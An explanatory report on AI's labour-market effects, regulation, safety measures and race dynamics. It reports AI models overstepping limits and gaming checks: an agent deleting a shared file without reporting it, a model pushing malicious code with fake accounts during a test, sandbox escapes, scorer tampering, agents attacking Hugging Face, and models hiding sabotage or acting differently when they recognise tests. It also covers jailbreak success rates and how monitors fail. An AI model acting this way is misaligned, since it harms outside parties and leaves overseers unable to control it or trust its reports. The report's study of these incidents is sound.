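Price sensitivity is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by 1%. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25%. Cheaper tax preparation would attract little extra demand, so its price sensitivity might be 0.5, and jobs would fall by 11%. For custom software, price sensitivity might be 2, and jobs would rise by 25%.

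In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science separated how widely people use AI from how many jobs are lost, to avoid confusing the two. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear. AI is about as capable in "Transformation Economy", but jobs are lost because firms remove people from most tasks.

So far, most employers say AI has not changed how many people they employ. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had changed their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier. In the UK, 4% of the businesses that use AI say it has reduced their headcount, The Next Web reports. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next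 three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

These surveys could miss a change in who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the payroll records of millions of American workers and found that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks and did not appear where they mainly use it for assistance. High interest rates and over-hiring by technology firms may explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to remove the effects of shocks that hit whole firms.

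By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found essentially no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, using a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations linked to official records. Both results can be true because an employer can hire fewer beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. Both studies mostly describe a time before AI could complete day-long tasks, so neither is a reliable guide to 2027.

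It is also unclear which workers gain most. Early studies of customer support found the largest improvements among beginners. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* which found that less experienced programmers use AI most but experienced ones get the productivity gains. A study of later tools by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. If seniors do gain more, employers have less reason to hire and train juniors, and may be short of experienced staff ten years later.

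### Harm without malice or malfunction

People may check a system less as they come to rely on it, so more errors can get past them even if the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so ten get past. An improved version is wrong in 20 cases, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 30% of the errors, so 14 get past.

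Medicine provides some evidence that reliance has this effect. In studies reviewed by Sánchez, doctors read scans less accurately when AI made a wrong suggestion, and even doctors trained to understand AI followed its mistakes. Skills can also fade, which would matter most when the software was unavailable. After one group of doctors had used AI routinely in colonoscopies, the rate at which they found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study compared the same service before and after AI was introduced and was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

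People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial of written medical cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access apparently either ignored good advice or used the model badly. People therefore need to match their reliance on a system to how good it is at the task, which is difficult when they rarely learn whether an answer was right.

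People use AI tools they distrust when they find them convenient, and they do not necessarily check the answers. In a June 2025 Census survey reported in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 35% of respondents said their household used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted that information. Most UK businesses with concerns about data security or accuracy deploy AI anyway.

### The argument that adoption will be slow

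Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption gives society time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and changing how organisations work. The large gains from electric motors took decades because factory owners first had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a sudden jump in capability does not cause an equally sudden change in society, and people keep control by deciding what to delegate.

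They conclude from this that, since nobody can predict which harms will come, governments should build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure. Examples include better software defences, stronger institutions and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in few hands because they think this would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

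Adoption since then has been quick by some measures. In the UK, the share of larger businesses using AI has nearly tripled since late 2023. When an earlier survey suggested that generative AI was spreading faster than personal computers had, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their essay that a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, whereas a computer was a large purchase, and that a count of users ignores how many hours they spend. The 2026 data support their point about hours. Nearly half of American workers use AI, but it takes up about one working hour in sixteen, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

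Software fits the argument less well. He and colleagues describe a company that handed most of its code-writing and much of its code review to AI in under two years. The company was unusually keen to use AI and had no limit on its AI budget, so other firms will probably take longer. But software companies include AI developers, and if they adopt AI quickly, they could sooner build systems that need less reorganisation to be useful.

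The argument also has a gap concerning harm, because attackers can adapt faster than hospitals. Slow adoption by legitimate users therefore delays the benefits and defences more than the attacks. This makes resilience more urgent and weakens the claim that there will be plenty of time to build it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed, resilience is still a good investment, but it may not be enough on its own.

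### Tools that change how people use AI

A regulator can restrict a licensed use of AI within days, because it already has the power to change the licence. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it reported no collisions or injuries. The order ended one use of the cars but not the service, which continued on city streets.

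A regulator that acts quickly can do harm if it stops something that is safer than the alternative. According to Fortune, Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. That average covers many kinds of road and does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway. Regulators can also license autonomy once a developer has tested it. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system that screens for eye disease without a specialist met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

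General-purpose chatbots need no such licence in the United States, so state governments have turned to the courts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI points to its protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The suits came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and a final judgment could take several more years.

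Liability can change companies' behaviour before any verdict if they expect to pay. Suppose a human check costs £50,000 a year and prevents £200,000 of expected harm to other people. A company that considers only its own costs will keep the check if it expects to pay for at least a quarter of that harm. But it is hard to prove what a chatbot caused when a person has relied on it for months, so companies may expect to pay for much less.

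When a government buys AI, it can avoid the courts by writing its conditions into the contract. Several Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI in breast screening after the trial. A health service that buys only systems with comparable evidence gives developers a reason to run trials, but its purchasing doesn't influence what people use at home.

Training helps with a shortage of skills, which UK businesses name as one of the main reasons for not using AI. It may do less to prevent over-reliance, since trained doctors still followed wrong advice. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that the benefits of AI at work go disproportionately to people who already have good jobs. Public training could narrow that gap if it reached people whose employers offer none.

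A government can also limit autonomy directly by requiring human approval for certain decisions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them. But a company can easily comply with such a rule without reviewing decisions carefully. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. An inspector who counted only approvals would have missed the decline. Regulators could instead plant known errors among cases and measure how many reviewers catch.

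## Safety measures: what they prevent and why they lag

Having a person check an AI system's work is one safety measure. Developers can also train the model differently, filter its output, limit what it can access, or test it before release. Everyone else can prepare for the attacks and accidents that these measures don't prevent. Each measure reduces a different part of the harm expression and fails in a different way.

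### What each measure acts on

Alignment training shapes the model's aims. The model attempts many tasks, people or other models score the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This mainly lowers the share of uses that end in failure. If the model also learns to refuse criminals, it lowers their chance of success. The method fails when the score doesn't reflect the quality of the work, because the model can learn to satisfy the scorer instead of the user, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

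Safeguards act on the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model: Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which is for vetted organisations. Automated filters scan Fable's conversations for hacking and dangerous biology, and pass risky requests to a weaker model. This makes attempts at misuse less likely to succeed. Users of open-weight models can remove such filters, so developers of those models depend more on keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

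Filters fail when attackers find wording that gets past them (a "jailbreak") and when they block legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first version's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them harmless. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new filters just as strong, but the drop in blocks doesn't show this, since a filter that missed more attacks would also block less.

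The security company Gray Swan tests AI safeguards. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. A developer that bans suspicious accounts can stop most people long before the fiftieth attempt.

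Evaluation measures a model's abilities and tendencies. It does not reduce risk by itself, but it helps developers decide how strong other safety measures must be. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It therefore kept its existing biological safeguards. A falsely reassuring test is dangerous because it can lead a developer to leave out a protection the model needs.

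Monitoring and security work outside the model. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an action. Security limits the networks, files and passwords an agent can reach. Together they lower the chance that a harmful action succeeds and the damage if it does. They fail when the monitor misses something or reacts too late, or when someone has left a connection open.

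Society's defences include software repairs, vaccines and bank checks on unusual payments. They work regardless of who built the attacker's model, but they take time to reach everyone and are never complete. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that fewer and subtler flaws remained after each round. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

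Several imperfect measures can add up to strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose 2% of misuse attempts get past a filter, a monitor misses 20% of those, and outside defences fail to stop half of the rest. Then 0.2% of attempts succeed. But if the filter and the monitor rely on similar models, the same trick may get past both. If every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, 1% of attempts succeed, five times as many.

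### Why safety work starts late

Many problems appear only once a system exists. In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. AISI had left internet access on, as usual, and Anthropic's hacking safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

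AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work at the end of September: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. None of these changes required a new invention, and the incident showed that the tests badly needed them. After this and similar incidents, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low".

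Tests also cover a shrinking share of what people do with AI. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, a standard rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

*Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A tester needs about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could pass that test and still fail ten times a day. Longer tasks are harder to test because an agent that chooses among three actions at each step can take 59,049 different paths through a task of ten steps, and about 3.5 billion through one of 20. Searching for the worst cases instead of sampling at random helps a great deal, but someone has to think of those cases first.

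Results from older models are only partial evidence about the safety of newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) counts earlier experience as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A developer can study such a change only after training the model, when competition is already a reason to release it quickly.

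### Models that recognise tests

A test is most useful when the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words to see whether it acted on that possibility. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in cheema's critical post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

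The missing information could matter a lot:

*Measured rate = share of tests recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised*

Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 3% of runs, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises this in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it recognises this in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 75% of the rest. These are extreme cases, and a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test would misbehave in 3% of both kinds of run. Evaluators cannot tell which case they are seeing from the 3% figure alone.

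Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test, or seem to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

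Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays but remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Both could contribute, and a developer would need to know how much each did before relying on the improvement.

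One remedy is to let outside testers look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need this access because tests based only on a model's responses are increasingly unreliable for detecting deception. But developers would have to share some of their most valuable secrets. Another difficulty is that models now help to build the tests. Developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software that evaluated them, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, which warns that a misaligned model could sabotage that software.

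### Why monitoring is getting harder

Because tests cannot show for certain how a model will behave, developers also need to monitor it in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December warning, tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it first raised the problem in May.

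Written reasoning is one of the most useful of these properties because it may show an agent's plan before the agent acts. In an earlier AISI experiment, researchers placed models in the middle of work that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as benign. For two older Claude models, the figure was 5% to 8%. AISI did not know why. A monitor that checked only the finished work could have missed the sabotage, and if future models stop writing their plans down, a monitor that checks reasoning could miss it too. For this reason, IAPS wants developers to keep reasoning readable.

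Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it raises 90 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. Having people check every alarm makes the agents slow and expensive to run, but if the operator makes the monitor less sensitive, it misses more harmful actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so an operator may not know the rates needed for this calculation.

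### Measured progress and large differences

Despite these problems, some unwanted behaviour has become much rarer in tests. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5, released in June, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, Pogorelec reports. Most of the improvement came earlier, since Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, but acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

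Gray Swan compared developers by running agents through 25 scenarios and measuring the share of runs in which they cheated, for instance by tampering with the program that scored them. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
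| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary far too widely between models to be chance, so a capable agent need not cheat often. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer should check the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little.

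Testers choose situations that offer a tempting shortcut, so these rates don't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary tasks. If one real task in 100 offers such a shortcut, and Fable 5.2 cheats as often there as in the test, it would cheat in 0.041% of tasks, or 4,100 times a day in a service that handles ten million tasks a day. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on what users ask for and whether the model recognised the test.

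The rates can also be too low, because some cheating may go undetected. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treated the results as lower limits. NIST, which used an automated tool and had people confirm each case, warned against reading its figures as absolute claims about any model.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that harm could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models may find more harmful and harder-to-detect methods. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor misbehaviour predicts serious misbehaviour. This is plausible, since the same training shapes both. But a test on low-stakes tasks cannot confirm it, and a model with a low cheating rate could still behave badly in a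 situation nobody tested.

### A release that failed its developer's own standard

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

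This is good evidence that a voluntary standard can delay a product that a company wants to sell. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But it is unclear whether the extra weeks made the model safer, because Gray Swan's front page gives no result for the shelved version to compare with the new one. The decision was also made easier because OpenAI had another GPT-6.1 model to sell in the meantime and Astra's successor was only weeks away. A company with nothing else to sell and a rival about to overtake it would face a harder choice. Shelving a release also keeps a model from customers but does not by itself stop the company from using it internally.

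Under voluntary rules, the company writes the standard, can revise it, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can be an improvement, but outsiders cannot block it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but he disputes the company's conclusion on automated AI research.

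Outside reviewers help, but the company sets limits on their work. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. To Anthropic's credit, it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers cannot know whether it would have allowed a harsher review to appear. No voluntary rule requires developers to invite outside reviewers.

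### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary practices into legal duties.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
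| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

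The European rules go furthest, because they require developers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they handle them. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. The Commission has been able to impose such fines for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use this power.

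California's law mostly holds companies to their own promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the safety framework they publish, and an early dispute showed how much depends on its wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

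So far, SB 53 has most clearly changed what companies write down. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet the law, and its September *System Card* assesses Mythos 5.1 under both that document and the company's older voluntary policy. Anthropic was already testing for the risks involved before the law existed, so the new framework is weak evidence that its models are any safer. The law may matter more for developers that had published little, and it prevents all the developers it covers from quietly abandoning their frameworks. The $1 million fine adds little pressure, because OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1 million every ten minutes.

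SB 53 also covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally. The EU rules cover these risks less clearly because they apply to models on the European market. But SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If a company's agents broke into another firm's computers and hurt nobody, the company might not have to report it, unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

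In a real example of that gap, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action. The White House decided not to publish its evaluation framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

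The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

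The FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence that voluntary reviewers never see. Its power to act against deception works best on specific safety claims that turn out to be false, so the companies that publish the most about their tests and failures may be the easiest to pursue. If the inquiry led to companies being penalised for their candour, developers would have a reason to disclose less. California's publication requirement limits how much they could withhold, but it does not require anything as detailed as Anthropic's account of the nine runs in July.

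## Geopolitics: rivalry and cooperation between states

A government can enforce safety laws only on companies under its jurisdiction, and governments hesitate to burden their own developers if rival countries don't do the same. Researchers study this problem with models of races in which each competitor can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins:

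*Score = c − s*

After that, only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, *µ* is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe. The gain and the loss balance when:

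*s = µ ÷ (e × number of teams) = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75*

The chance of disaster is therefore 25%. Racing gives each team an expected payoff of 0.375 under the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), compared with 0.5 if both teams were completely safe. Neither team can improve its expected payoff by becoming more careful alone.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

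| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Having more teams raises the risk because each is less likely to win. A team that expects to win one race in five loses little by making its own AI less safe, but gains just as much from overtaking the others. Hostility between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

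Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. If the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 1.0, the follower must set its safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's to overtake. With full enmity, the follower prefers any chance of success to losing, so the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 if it wants to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With half enmity, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, because the follower would have to drop to 0.2 to catch up, and would gain nothing over letting the leader win.

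Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Mainly the weak teams then take risks, and they rarely win against many rivals. With enmity at half its maximum and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Nobody can measure enmity or *µ* for real companies or states, so the model shows the direction of each effect but not its size. It also assumes that precautions always slow development. OpenAI's two-week pause in July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, suggests that taking too few precautions can slow it too.

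### Where later models disagree

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states:

*Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))*

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information unless small leads nearly settle the race, so the case for secrecy is much weaker than the earlier model suggests.

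*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A more hostile state that is fairly close behind may use a risky version anyway, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when all competitors know each other's capabilities.

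Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a new technique cuts a military system's chance of causing a disaster from 40% to 10%. If both states would deploy the safer version but not the original, the technique raises the risk from zero to 10%. Safety research is still worth doing, since states may deploy the system even without the technique, but it does not replace an agreement about what to deploy.

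*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the point about followers with an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour, not just a taste for risk, helped drive unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the result gives some reason to doubt that reckless leaders alone cause races.

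### Companies that want a slowdown but cannot easily agree on one

In 2026 some of the competitors asked for limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki did so publicly, and laboratory staff urged a slowdown in September, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). A company can want limits and still move fast because, in the models, it gains if everyone slows down but loses if it slows down alone.

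Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a common limit on capability research would change the risk of catastrophe. If three companies each spend half their compute on capability research, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts that limit, its rivals slow down only partly. If all three instead had to spend a quarter of their compute on safety, with no limit on speed, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

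The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project and are not measurements. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show how dangerous the real race is, but is more useful for comparing policies. Even those comparisons depend heavily on whether researchers can learn as much about safety from today's AI models as from more powerful ones. If they can't, delay is less beneficial.

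The industry's main joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could reduce risk, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

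Competition law makes a stronger agreement risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American law does not normally treat similar public statements as an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies coordinated. A signed agreement to delay new models would give a future plaintiff that evidence. It would also look much like a cartel, since customers would get fewer products and might pay more.

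Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because companies can probably share test methods under existing law, but a joint limit on training is far more open to antitrust challenge. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies see what officials plan to prosecute, but it would not stop private suits like the one in September. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because companies would be following the law rather than agreeing on a limit among themselves.

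The race models also fail to explain some cases of restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without an agreement from anyone else. Companies respond to competitors, but also to customers, courts and investors, which the models leave out.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Two weeks later he received President Xi Jinping in Washington. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

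The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

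Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", which neither side has defined. Bessent reported an agreement on military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision, then that no major operation should start without a human involved. The second version is much weaker, because a drone could choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.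 China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

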